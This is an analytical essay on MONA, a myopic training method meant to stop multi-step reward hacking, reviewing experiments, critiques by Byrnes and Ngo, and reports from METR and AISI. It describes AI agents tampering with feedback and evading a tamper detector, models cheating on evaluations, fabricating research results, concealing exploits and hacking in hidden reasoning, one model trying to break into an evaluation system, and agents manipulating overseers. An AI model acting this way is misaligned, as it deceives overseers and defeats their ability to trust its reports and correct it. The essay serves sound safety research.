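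A proof in the hindsight paper depends on the same difference. If the evaluator sees N further steps of the outcome, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. The error is therefore negligible if the evaluator sees enough steps and values them correctly. In Camera Dropbox, an evaluator who relied on the blocked camera would value them incorrectly.

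For a shopping assistant, the evidence clearly favours hindsight, since customers can soon check what they bought. The case against hindsight rests on one experiment and on reasoning about systems more capable than today's. That reasoning is more persuasive the longer a task lasts and the more the agent can affect what evaluators see. Liang and colleagues note that simple simulations may not capture the consequences of complex, multi-stage processes.

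### Rating an action the agent does not take

Single-step hacks can also be tackled without using outcomes. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that can interfere with their feedback. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer about the other, and trains only on the overseer's answer.

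Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. The overseer's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, which adds 5 on average to both scores. Working then scores 6 and tampering scores 5, the same difference as with uncorrupted feedback. The proof shows more generally that corruption has no effect on the average policy-gradient update if it raises all answers equally.

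The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent receives feedback through the distance between two blocks, and it can change that distance by pushing them. Approval came from a network that had learned the task from feedback the agent could not alter. The table gives averages over two training runs. Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates a value for each action.

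| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL with feedback the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agents with myopic approval resemble MONA agents whose only reward is approval. They tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, as MONA's theory predicts. The experiment came four years before the MONA experiments and used a more complex world than Camera Dropbox. It was less controlled, however, because the ordinary RL agent learned from rewards instead of approval, so the comparison changes both the feedback and the horizon.

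Uesato and colleagues also trained an ordinary RL agent with a penalty for tampering that a detector flagged. In a preliminary check on another agent, the detector had caught every episode with tampering. The penalized agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. This supports the concern that training against a monitor teaches an agent to evade it.

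Decoupling removes much of the opportunistic tampering that remains after myopic training, so the two methods complement each other. It does not help when an action improves only its own rating. For example, an agent can attach a misleading argument to a proposed action, and the overseer will read the argument whether or not the agent carries out the action. The proof also assumes accurate approval, which is harder to give when the overseer must judge an action that never happens.

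Farquhar and colleagues describe their frozen-model approval as conceptually related to this method. The two differ because the frozen model plays the episode to its end, which gives the overseer an outcome to learn from, while an action that the agent never takes has no outcome.

### Approval from trained classifiers

The apple-collecting agents and the Camera Dropbox agents had overseers built from the true reward, which real developers would not have. Heath tried a more modest source of approval in Camera Dropbox. He trained two simple classifiers on samples of time, state and action from recorded play. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. An action rated 0.6 for intended behaviour and 0.1 for hacking would get an approval of 0.5.

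In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it pushed in exactly one box only 11.9% of the time. The original MONA agent, trained with perfect approval, did so 99.9% of the time. Strong hacking did not return with any of the classifiers tested, at horizons of one or four steps.

This is weak evidence of safety, because hacking requires pushing in two boxes and this agent rarely pushed in even one. Its average intended return was −0.363. If its failed episodes ran to the 50-step limit, its successful ones must have taken about 35 steps on average, while the quickest solution from the usual starting positions takes four. The agent seems more likely to have occasionally bumped a box into the hole by accident than to have learned the task.

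Heath's training runs were also very short, lasting between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The best run had 1,536 steps, or around 30 full-length episodes. Most settings had only one run, so luck could account for some of the differences between them. The classifiers were logistic models, which are much simpler than the neural networks or language models that a developer would probably use. Heath acknowledges all of this, and says that longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

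One of the classifiers learned to recognise the hack from labelled examples, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that the overseer cannot recognise. A more demanding test would train the approval classifier only on examples of good and bad work, leave the camera trick out of the data, and run long enough that the agent could discover the trick.

This kind of approval uses outcomes to teach the overseer, not to score the agent's latest action. Readers of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues debated the limits of this approach. One proposed that a trusted, weaker model make the decisions while a stronger model gives advice and is rewarded only when the weaker one approves of it. Another warned that if the weaker model is also trained on results, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggests and will no longer constrain it. The first reader replied that the stronger model would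 still get no reward for ideas the weaker one could not understand. They agreed that a little training on results would be less risky than a lot. Without any such training, the proposal is essentially MONA.

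## Evidence from harder environments and from AI systems in use

In the programming, loan and gridworld tasks, agents trained with ordinary RL learned to hack and those trained with MONA didn't. In an appendix, Farquhar and colleagues describe a more complicated task they built, in which neither method produced the hack they were looking for.

### The auction experiment

In each episode, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent has a limit, the most it should pay, which varies from auction to auction around a stable average. An agent that wins below its limit earns the difference as reward. The researchers set the limits so that each agent had the higher limit in half of the auctions, and in some versions they let the agents exchange messages.

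Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents' bidding limits are 10 and 6 in one auction and reversed in the next. If both agents bid up to their limits, the one with the higher limit wins each auction at about 6 and earns about 4. If they collude, the agent with the lower limit stays out and the other pays 0.01, earning 9.99. Each agent wins one auction either way, so colluding more than doubles what each earns.

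Under MONA, the agents learned from one auction at a time, however many rounds of bidding it took. An agent with the lower limit therefore gained nothing by staying out, and it might win if it kept bidding. Farquhar and colleagues expected these agents to start low and bid up to their limits, and the agents did. The researchers expected ordinary RL, which counts rewards from the whole series of auctions, to teach the agents to take turns.

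The ordinary RL agents often tried to collude, and their rewards jumped when they succeeded. But they eventually settled on bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents had. Since ordinary RL never learned a stable hack, the comparison doesn't show whether MONA would have prevented one.

Farquhar and colleagues think the learning setup was probably the cause, because two agents were learning at once and the episodes were much longer than in their other language-model tasks. The rules may also have made collusion hard to sustain. In the last auction of a series, the weaker bidder has no reason to stay out, because no later auction remains in which the favour could be returned. If both agents expect it to bid then, staying out of the second-to-last auction earns no favour either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier auction.

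Ordinary RL failed to learn a profitable hack that was available, much as hacks rarely appeared in the early programming runs. The team had also tried more realistic settings at the start of the project, but said in the comments on their blog post that it was very hard to get even ordinary multi-step RL working with language models. They expected this to be easier by 2025. Without an experiment in a realistic setting, the best evidence about realistic tasks comes from models that companies trained for other purposes.

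### Training on single replies

The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback already resembles MONA. People rate single replies, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The rating of one reply doesn't affect how the model learns to write earlier ones, so training doesn't reward a chatbot for flattering a user in its first reply to get a better rating for its fifth. Training still rewards sycophancy within the rated reply, because it takes only one step.

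The MONA paper makes this comparison, and Byrnes agrees with it in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), despite his doubts about MONA. He writes that training from human feedback has a "MONA-like setup", which limits long-term power-seeking but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

Byrnes gives more weight to another explanation for why chatbots trained this way have not tried to seize power, which is that this kind of RL is too weak to create capable planners. In his view, most of a chatbot's abilities come from its earlier training on text, and when developers push the feedback training too hard, the chatbot produces harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over. If he is right, the record of these chatbots is poor evidence for myopic training, because weak RL would also have kept them from learning long plans.

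MONA extends the same principle to long tasks by combining the overseer's foresight with rewards from the environment at each step. For example, a coding agent might get immediate credit for a program that runs, while the overseer judges whether the program's design will be useful later.

### Training on the results of long tasks

Unlike MONA, newer training methods such as RL with verifiable rewards reinforce actions based on a task's final result. A program checks that result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests on software. If a coding agent takes 200 actions and the tests pass, training can reinforce all 200, including an early edit that made the tests easier to pass.

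Byrnes notes that models trained this way have often lied and cheated. He thinks the training still has some MONA-like features, which help limit the damage, but that researchers may give them up to gain capability at the expense of safety.

One commenter on his post argued that some protection remained because training favours a scheme only if it is rewarded within the period T of actions that each reward covers, and T was still fairly short in 2025. Another expected T to grow, possibly to a year or even ten, because many of the most valuable tasks depend on long memory. The first comment fits the gridworld results, where hacking appeared once the optimization horizon was long enough to include its reward.

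Even a short T gives little protection against ordinary cheating. An episode of a few hours is too short to reward slowly accumulating money or influence, but long enough for a model to weaken a test and then pass it.

### Was reward hacking rare?

Soon after the MONA paper appeared in January 2025, Shah wrote in the comments on the team's post that there "isn't much serious reward hacking going on at all", let alone hacking over several steps. The paper itself calls MONA "probably unnecessary" for current systems and advises developers to improve their monitoring first. In effect, this means relying on patching, which Farquhar and colleagues say works only under four conditions:

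- Overseers notice the bad behaviour.
- Designers can fix it without breaking the agent.
- They can switch the agent off and replace it.
- They can do all this before it causes serious damage.

Within months, there was evidence that hacking was more common than Shah's remark suggests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on general software tasks and on AI research engineering tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on the software tasks and roughly 30% of runs on the research tasks. On one research task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR saw similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in o1, which OpenAI had released before the MONA paper.

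By 2026, cheating was common enough to spoil some measurements. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

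| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of tasks in which a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Every model tested sometimes broke the rules of the task without being prompted to. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports rates for the five models ranging from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These figures aren't comparable with METR's rate for o3, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. AISI found no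 clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

Shah's claim that there was little serious hacking is therefore out of date. It was probably too optimistic even in early 2025, unless "serious" meant harmful outside a test. The advice to rely on monitoring and patching has held up better. Evaluators caught the cases described here, and companies can still withdraw or retrain a model. But designers have had trouble finding a lasting fix. AISI points out that developers have known about this kind of behaviour for more than a year, so training it away may not be easy.

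### How many steps did the hacks take?

Only multi-step hacks are relevant to MONA, and in a long task it can be hard to tell which hacks are multi-step. An agent almost always takes some action before it cheats, such as opening a file, but MONA gives little protection if honest work also requires that action.

The clearest multi-step case comes from METR's tests of Sol. In tasks that let a model submit intermediate versions of its work, Sol hid exploits in those submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, which it could use in later submissions. Under ordinary RL, a high final score would reinforce the submission containing the exploit. Under MONA, with each submission as one step, the final score would not reinforce earlier submissions. An overseer who noticed the exploit would mark that submission down, and one who missed it would have no reason to rate it above a submission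 without an exploit.

Other cases look more like single-step hacks. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked the research tasks so often because it could see the entire scoring function. A model that can already see the scoring code may need only one edit to exploit it. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI reports "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World. A model can fabricate a result in one action by writing it in a report. METR also saw Sol extract hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. This could be a single-step or multi-step hack, depending on whether Sol came across the code during normal work or had to take earlier steps to reach it.

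The AISI study includes both single-action and multi-action hacks. A model that searches the internet for a published solution may need only one action. In another case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model wrote code, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to break into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. It clearly took several coordinated actions, which shows that a model will attempt a long hack. But because the attempt earned nothing, it is little evidence of which rewards taught the model to do this.

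AISI used a language model to label individual actions as well as whole runs, so someone might be able to use its records to sort the hacks by length. The published results count runs and types of cheating instead. There is good evidence that current models attempt multi-step hacks, but no reliable estimate of how common these hacks are.

### A single-step hack learned in training

These evaluations measure how finished models behave, but they don't identify which part of training caused the behavior. Researchers can study the cause more directly by training open models themselves, as Golechha, Black and Bloom did in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They were checking an earlier result from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that models that learned to hack programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, an effect known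 as emergent misalignment.

Golechha and colleagues trained four open models on difficult programming problems and left three loopholes in the testing program. For example, a solution could make the program exit and signal success before any test had run. Passing the tests counted four times as much as formatting the reasoning correctly. When the prompt described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most training settings.

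Each of these hacks fits in a single submission of code, so MONA would have reinforced it just as ordinary RL did. The results also give some reason to doubt the assumption that single-step hacks are less dangerous, because learning even a simple hack could have wider effects on a model's behaviour. In one run, a small model that had learned to hack tried to frame a colleague in 65% of trials of a test for that behaviour. Much of this may have had other causes, since a comparison model with no loopholes to exploit also drifted towards misbehaviour. A larger model showed a smaller but clearer increase, to an average misalignment rate of about 6% across the tests. The effect was inconsistent between models and tests.

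### What outsiders cannot see

Golechha and colleagues needed their own version of the experiment partly because Anthropic has not published the details of its training. Outsiders generally don't know how many actions share a reward in a company's training, or whether a model encountered similar loopholes during that training. A model might also work out a hack by reasoning about the task, even if it was never rewarded for one. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

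An even greater difficulty is that MONA is meant to prevent hacks that overseers fail to notice, but researchers can count only the hacks they detect. Suppose a research agent chooses an easy dataset at the start of a project, which makes its method look impressive at the end. If the choice seems ordinary to everyone who reviews it, no cheating rate will include it, although it has the same structure as the weak tests in the programming experiment.

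AISI calls its own figures lower bounds for this reason. Asking the models did not solve the problem, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues found that this reasoning can also be misleading. Developers often add a penalty to RL that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, partly to limit reward hacking. With that penalty, some of the open models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

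A fall in visible cheating is therefore ambiguous. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported results from a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether they exceed their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Patching may have worked, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In June, METR had written that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ruling this out would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

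### Adoption

No AI laboratory appears to have announced that it trains its production models with MONA. Many companies use a closely related method, training on ratings of single replies, but they adopted it before MONA existed and for other reasons. Some may also train agents on step-by-step approval under another name, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

The lack of announcements is weak evidence against the method, because the researchers who proposed it advised developers not to use it yet. A reader of their blog post asked why companies hadn't already adopted MONA if it worked so well for training capable agents. Shah, who works at one of those companies, declined to speculate about their reasons. But he said he could suggest improvements to any leading laboratory, even judging only by its own capability goals.

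There are no public results for MONA at the scale of a commercial model or on tasks with hundreds of steps. Heath's small gridworld study appears to be the only published follow-up that tests the training method itself. The core MONA team has moved on to other work and said it would be glad to see others continue.

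## What the method costs in capability and in overseer effort

An agent trained with MONA would earn less observed reward and miss good strategies whose value the overseer could not foresee, and someone or something would have to judge its steps. Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance lost by using a safety method. Byrnes expects MONA's tax to be so high for very capable AI that the method would be close to useless. Shah thinks nobody yet knows how high the tax will be.

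### What the experiments measured

Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary RL "almost by definition". Ordinary RL trains on the total observed reward and MONA does not, so a perfect optimizer of that total cannot earn less than MONA. The "almost" is needed because real training is imperfect. When a long task ends in a single reward, for example, it is hard to tell under ordinary RL which of many actions earned it, and approval at each step could make learning easier.

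The experiments measured this loss, but ordinary RL earned its extra reward through hacks: putting a second box in the hole, using nationality, and writing trivial tests. The designers wanted MONA to forgo that reward.

None of the experiments measured the loss of good strategies. Measuring it would require a task in which ordinary RL finds a valuable strategy that the overseer cannot recognise in advance, and a trustworthy way to confirm its value afterwards. In the loan task no honest strategy could beat an average of 0.4, and in the gridworld the overseer already knew the shortest honest route. The loss may be smaller than it first seems. Farquhar and colleagues point out in their blog post that an agent trained with MONA could still work at a speed and scale that people cannot, or invent a strategy and explain to the overseer why it would work. It would miss strategies that still look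 bad after the explanation, or that nobody can explain.

The experiments did not measure overseer effort. Both methods received the same feedback on each step, which was the right way to isolate the effect of myopic training. But a company that trains its agents on final results has no step-by-step feedback, so to use MONA it would have to produce all of the approval. This took little effort in the experiments because a frozen copy of Gemini or a table of computed values supplied the approval.

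### Byrnes's objection

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines two teams, one that must train its AI with this method and one that may use any method, and asks how much more powerful the second team's AI would be. In 2023 he thought the second team might have no advantage, or even a disadvantage, with the systems of the day. For AI powerful enough to transform the world, he doubted that the first team's system could get anything significant done.

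He begins by arguing that such an agent has reason to care about very little. He compares it to an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end on pressing Send and that the boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. Even lazy employees normally know they will have to deal with the reply and face a performance review, but this one cares only about how the email looks to the boss. The project therefore moves forward only as far as the boss's judgement can guide it.

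Suppose an agent is designing an aircraft and proposes to ask the bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This could be an excellent question or a pointless one, and an overseer who has not followed the design closely can't tell which. Because training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, the overseer would have to pick out the one useful proposal from a thousand or a million that sound similarly reasonable. Byrnes thinks judging steps this well would be nearly as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

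He expects particular trouble with steps meant to gather information. In his example, an agent working on laser sensors for cars wants to buy a safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about a rule, but the overseer cannot see whether it really is unsure. Say, with invented numbers, that getting the rule wrong would cost $10,000 and that the document would settle the question. If the overseer thinks the agent has a 50% chance of being wrong, the purchase seems to save $5,000 on average. If the true chance is 1%, it saves only $100 on average, so the project loses $125. An overseer who happens to know the rule might make the opposite mistake and reject a purchase the agent needs.

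Byrnes adds that the method rules out moves like AlphaGo's Move 37. In his July 2025 post *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he again rejects MONA, mainly because he thinks it limits capability, and refers readers to the earlier essay for his reasons. In the comments, Shah replied to the passage on MONA, discussing power-seeking and long-term desires but not the capability objection.

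Byrnes's objection concerns a future kind of AI that learns as he thinks the human brain does, by planning with a learned model of the world, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. They probably apply only in part, because a language model starts with habits it learned from text by people who were trying to get things done, so most of its proposals are sensible even before it is trained on approval. In the programming experiment, the MONA agent's tests stayed varied even though the overseer gave no credit for coverage. Those habits become less reliable the more strongly training optimizes for approval. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for an agent that must learn most of its skill from the overseer's scores, and weakest for an already capable model that is trained only lightly.

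### Is judging a step easier than finding it?

Byrnes and Shah disagree about how much easier it is to judge a plan than to come up with one. If judging is much easier, an overseer can steer an agent that is better at the task than the overseer is. Farquhar and colleagues say that evaluating a plan is easier in practice than generating and executing one, and they base their preferred form of approval on this. A reader of their blog post worked out what follows for different tasks. Where anyone can see that an idea is good, MONA might match the best models trained by ordinary RL. Where judging is hard but still easier than inventing, the agent may drift towards flattering its judge. Where judging is harder than inventing, the agent adds nothing to what the overseer could do alone.

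MONA's overseer has to judge how much a step will help before the work is finished, which is often harder than checking a finished product such as a completed sudoku. In chess, judging whether a quiet move is good can take nearly as much skill as finding it. Other steps have merits that are visible at once. The overseer's job in the programming experiment was easy because a unit test is valid or invalid whatever happens later. MONA should sacrifice the least capability and require the least overseer effort on tasks made up of steps like that. It will probably sacrifice and require the most on long, open-ended projects, which are also where its proponents most want to use it. The theorem that MONA can outperform an expert does not help here, since it assumes exact approval.

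Shah points out in his comments that the overseer sees the history of the episode as well as the latest step, which partly answers the aircraft example. This helps more with language models than with the brain-like systems Byrnes describes, because a language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works on a task, and most of what it has learned about the project is in text that an overseer can also read. Reading it all still takes effort, and a model may use it in ways the text does not reveal.

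An overseer's poor judgement can also lead an agent to undo its own work. An overseer who prefers one software design on Monday and a different one on Tuesday could keep an agent rebuilding the same program. Another reader compared MONA to an economic model in which each generation maximizes its own welfare and may undo the previous one's work. The reply under the blog post was that a good overseer should prevent most of this by supporting long-term plans, but that it could happen if the overseer were bad enough.

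### Agents that impress the judge

A reader asked Shah how MONA would train a general agent that uses a computer, and suspected that the agent would learn to take actions that look good to its judges without getting anything done. This would be a single-step reward hack, so nothing in MONA's design prevents it.

Shah replied that he saw no reason to expect it from a system that was still less capable than people. An inattentive overseer might approve of a click on a restaurant's menu when the task was to book a table. But the agent's next good action would be to go back, and an overseer who could see the mistake would be unlikely to repeat it. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but useful. He took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes, the comparison that matters for Byrnes's objection.

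He recommended showing the overseer the state that follows each action and making the actions much larger than single clicks. He thought a person or a language model could then judge them without further help.

Another commenter proposed a debate about every step for more capable agents. A human rater sees the problem, an intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two candidates for the next step, and two models argue over which candidate is better. One might point out that an impressive step only rephrases something from 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier, or that a step seems irrelevant and may hide a coded message. The rater should also mark down any leap that is hard to follow, even a correct one, and prefer several clear steps to the same conclusion. A judge model learns to imitate the rater, the debaters learn to persuade the judge, and the judge's scores are used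 to train the model that supplies MONA's approval.

The commenter thought this would hold up for agents below superhuman level and for reasoning of less than about a million tokens. Longer reasoning or a cleverer agent might confuse the rater so much that the ratings no longer tracked real progress. But the alternative is to judge only the result, and the commenter argued that people are clearly easier to fool about the result of a weeks-long task than about one step. That argument is persuasive when nobody can check the result reliably, but when a program can, as with a mathematical answer, judging the result may take less effort and be harder to fool.

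Byrnes is more pessimistic about capable agents. He expects the explanations that accompany their proposals to grow more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the overseer cannot check them. He agrees that this is much less bad than an agent manipulating people into helping it escape, but it still wastes the overseer's judgement, which is the agent's only source of direction. None of the MONA experiments tested this, since the agents had no way to argue for their actions.

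### The overseer as the agent

If the overseer can recognise good steps, it might be able to do the task itself. A reader of the blog post asked why Farquhar and colleagues had compared MONA only with ordinary RL and not with an overseer model that chooses each action directly, perhaps with the ability to look at the result and undo it. Such a system would need no RL, and the reader expected it to hack no more than MONA does. The reader described three things a MONA agent could learn to do: choose what the overseer would have chosen anyway, choose actions that impress the overseer but are useless, or find useful actions that the overseer would not have thought of. MONA is worthwhile only in the last case.

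The team had not run this comparison but thought its existing curves suggested the last case. The agent starts as the same model as the overseer, so its intended reward before training shows roughly what the overseer would achieve alone. That reward rose under MONA in both language-model tasks. The team conceded in its reply that the overseer was stronger in the programming task, because only the agent had the "bad programmer" prompt. It also said some of the improvement came from feedback that no AI supplied, such as whether the loan decision was right, and called this a realistic picture of future training.

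Given those concessions, the experiments give the inference little support. In the loan task, the agent learned to make better decisions than a frozen model, but it learned this from the labels in the data, not from the approval of its summaries. In the programming task, Gemini without the handicapping prompt had almost nothing left to learn, so an overseer that wrote the tests and the program itself would probably have done about as well as the MONA agent. In Camera Dropbox, the overseer already had a solution to the task. MONA improved on the untrained agent in each case, but no experiment has yet shown an agent becoming better than its overseer by learning from that overseer's approval.

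The missing comparison would be easy to run on these tasks because both already have a held-out measure of reward hacking. It would be more informative on a task where the overseer is good at judging the work but mediocre at doing it.

### How large a step should be

Most tasks have a natural step, such as one reply in a conversation or one request to a website, but designers can combine several of these into one step or split them into smaller ones. This choice affects all three drawbacks.

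The reader who asked about computer use imagined a training run with 1 trillion basic actions of about 10 tokens each, and 10,000 tokens of debate about every action. Shah suggested steps of perhaps 100 such actions. If the debate about each step stayed the same length, the totals would be:

| | One action per step | 100 actions per step |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to judge | 1 trillion | 10 billion |
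| Tokens the agent writes | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Tokens of debate | 10,000 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Debate relative to the agent's own output | 1,000 times | 10 times |

Larger steps can also be easier to rank. In the earlier gridworld example, two moves differed in value by 0.02, and an overseer with random errors of 0.3 gave the better one higher approval only about 52% of the time. If a step covered ten moves and the difference grew to 0.2, the same overseer would be right about 68% of the time. With small steps, the overseer therefore has to make more judgements and finer ones, and has to foresee more of the task.

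Safety limits how large the steps can be, because MONA does nothing to prevent a hack that fits inside one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, while keeping it safely smaller than the smallest step in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. This allows long steps for a weak agent, but they say that for a strongly superhuman one the limit may be severe and nobody will know exactly where it lies. If an agent could do serious harm with a single email, the overseer would need to evaluate every email, and perhaps every paragraph.

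The limit applies to what the agent does between judgements, not to how long it thinks. In the version Byrnes describes, an agent might think for five hours without access to the internet or people, then propose one email, and the overseer would judge only the email. Longer thinking is therefore a way to improve each step without adding judgements. Byrnes doubts that developers could restrict this thinking much without making the agent useless, although he also sees danger in leaving it unrestricted.

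Some work may be hard to divide into steps of any size. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post had come to think many AI tasks are hard to break into pieces short enough to avoid long stretches of outcome-based training. A novelist's choice of narrator, for instance, is a small step, but an editor may need to read half the book to judge it.

### Paying for approval

The agent needs approval only during training, and in the scheme Byrnes describes, people audit a small fraction of the training steps. A model trained on people's ratings can also supply the rest. Still, the 800,000 step labels that OpenAI researchers used for their 2023 mathematics study would take about 13,300 hours to produce, assuming one minute per label. A step in a long software project could take far longer to judge.

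The cheapest substitute for this labour is to calculate step scores from results, as Math-Shepherd does, but Farquhar and colleagues rule out such methods. A company that adopted MONA would lose one of the main ways developers have made step-by-step feedback affordable.

The same rule determines which experiments are evidence of how MONA affects capability and overseer effort. A language-model agent may well learn faster from a reward at every step than from one reward at the end. If the step rewards came from outcomes, the improvement shows only that the training made better use of outcomes. If they came from independent judgement but the training added them up over the episode, the agent could still learn to act early in ways that raise its later scores. A fair test would train the same model on final results alone, on approval with ordinary RL, and on approval with MONA, then compare the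 agents on an intended reward that was not used in training. It would also have to report how much overseer effort the approval required.

### Whether to develop it early

Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for most current systems. They make an exception for a developer who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and does not trust the monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which can leave behind resistant bacteria. Otherwise, they think the method should be studied now for use on much more capable systems.

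In an online discussion in February 2025, another safety researcher questioned whether early study was worthwhile. He argued that if long-term optimization caused visible problems, companies would shorten the optimization horizon without needing experiments on toy tasks. If the problems were invisible, someone would need strong evidence that they existed before adopting a remedy. He doubted that the models companies would first use to speed up safety research would have invisible multi-step hacks, and preferred to put the same resources into using weaker models where possible or containing untrusted ones. He would have changed his advice if the alignment tax were tiny and there were decent evidence that MONA prevents invisible catastrophic hacks.

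Shah answered that the benefits of MONA could be measurable even when the hacks were not visible. Suppose a coding agent trained with ordinary RL learns to leave out error checks because this makes programs run faster. When the programs fail months later, the developers blame the difficulty of anticipating everything. If they also trained an agent with MONA, they might notice that its code had fewer bugs, even without identifying the original hack.

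Shah also said that MONA had been about as hard to run as ordinary RL and could go into production almost immediately, but that a company's first attempt would probably go badly if it waited until it needed the method. The hard part would be producing approval good enough for the agent to perform well, which he considered by far the biggest open question. Companies therefore have good reason to start early. They can copy the small change to the training algorithm from the published code, but the three main experiments gave little practice in producing good approval, because their overseers had easy jobs or ready-made answers.

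Even with good approval, a rival could gain a competitive advantage by skipping the method and training for the highest score. In the blog post, Farquhar says he hopes a coalition would support AI systems that are good enough to give people what they want without being as powerful as possible, but he calls this a gamble.

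## Whether an agent trained this way still pursues long-term goals

MONA rewards an agent only for its present action, but the agent may still have long-term goals, just as an employee who is paid daily may be working to buy a house. Theorem 3.1 describes the training objective, and a neural network can learn goals that differ from it, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

Farquhar and colleagues sometimes blur this distinction. When they explain the theorem, they write that MONA makes an agent indifferent to what it achieves later, so it won't choose to set up a hack even if it knows how. The theorem supports only the weaker claim they make elsewhere in the paper, that MONA only removes RL's incentive and that a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue hacks that RL doesn't encourage.

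### Ngo's argument

In his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned the safety benefits of such training. Farquhar and colleagues trace their own concern about long-term goals largely to discussions like this one.

Ngo compares two agents. Ordinary RL trains one to maximize its total reward. The other learns one step at a time, but its score for each action includes the highest total reward it could earn afterward. Both agents score well by choosing actions that lead to high rewards later, and planning helps them find those actions. Similarly, a chess program that predicts which move a grandmaster will rate highest may need to look as far ahead as one that plays to win.

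Ngo also shows that designers can turn any one-step scoring rule into an equivalent reward for ordinary RL. Let M(s, a) be the score for action a in state s, including approval. The equivalent reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is the best score available there. In the earlier invented example, MONA scored action A at 0.5 and action B at 0.8. The best score on the next step was 1.0 after A, using the trick, and 0.7 after B. With no discount, the formula gives first-step rewards of −0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. Ordinary RL adds the later rewards back, so the totals are again 0.5 and 0.8, and the agent chooses B.

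The formula is correct, but to use it here designers would need to know the best score available after A. That score comes from the trick, so designers who don't know about the trick can't subtract its value in advance. Ngo expects designers to get close to the equivalent reward in practice, which seems optimistic for hacks nobody has noticed. So the equivalence doesn't make ordinary RL on a flawed reward as safe as MONA, but it does show that one-step scoring can favour exactly the same behaviour as long-range optimization, and can therefore favour an agent that plans.

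Ngo then argues that a far-sighted overseer is open to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the whole book includes propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, is influenced by the propaganda in it, and rates the paragraph a little higher. Training then reinforces planning to manipulate the overseer. If the overseer's predictions are too vague to reproduce the propaganda, Ngo thinks they will usually be too vague to guide difficult work. For example, an overseer of rocket construction may have to know months ahead which bolts the rocket will need.

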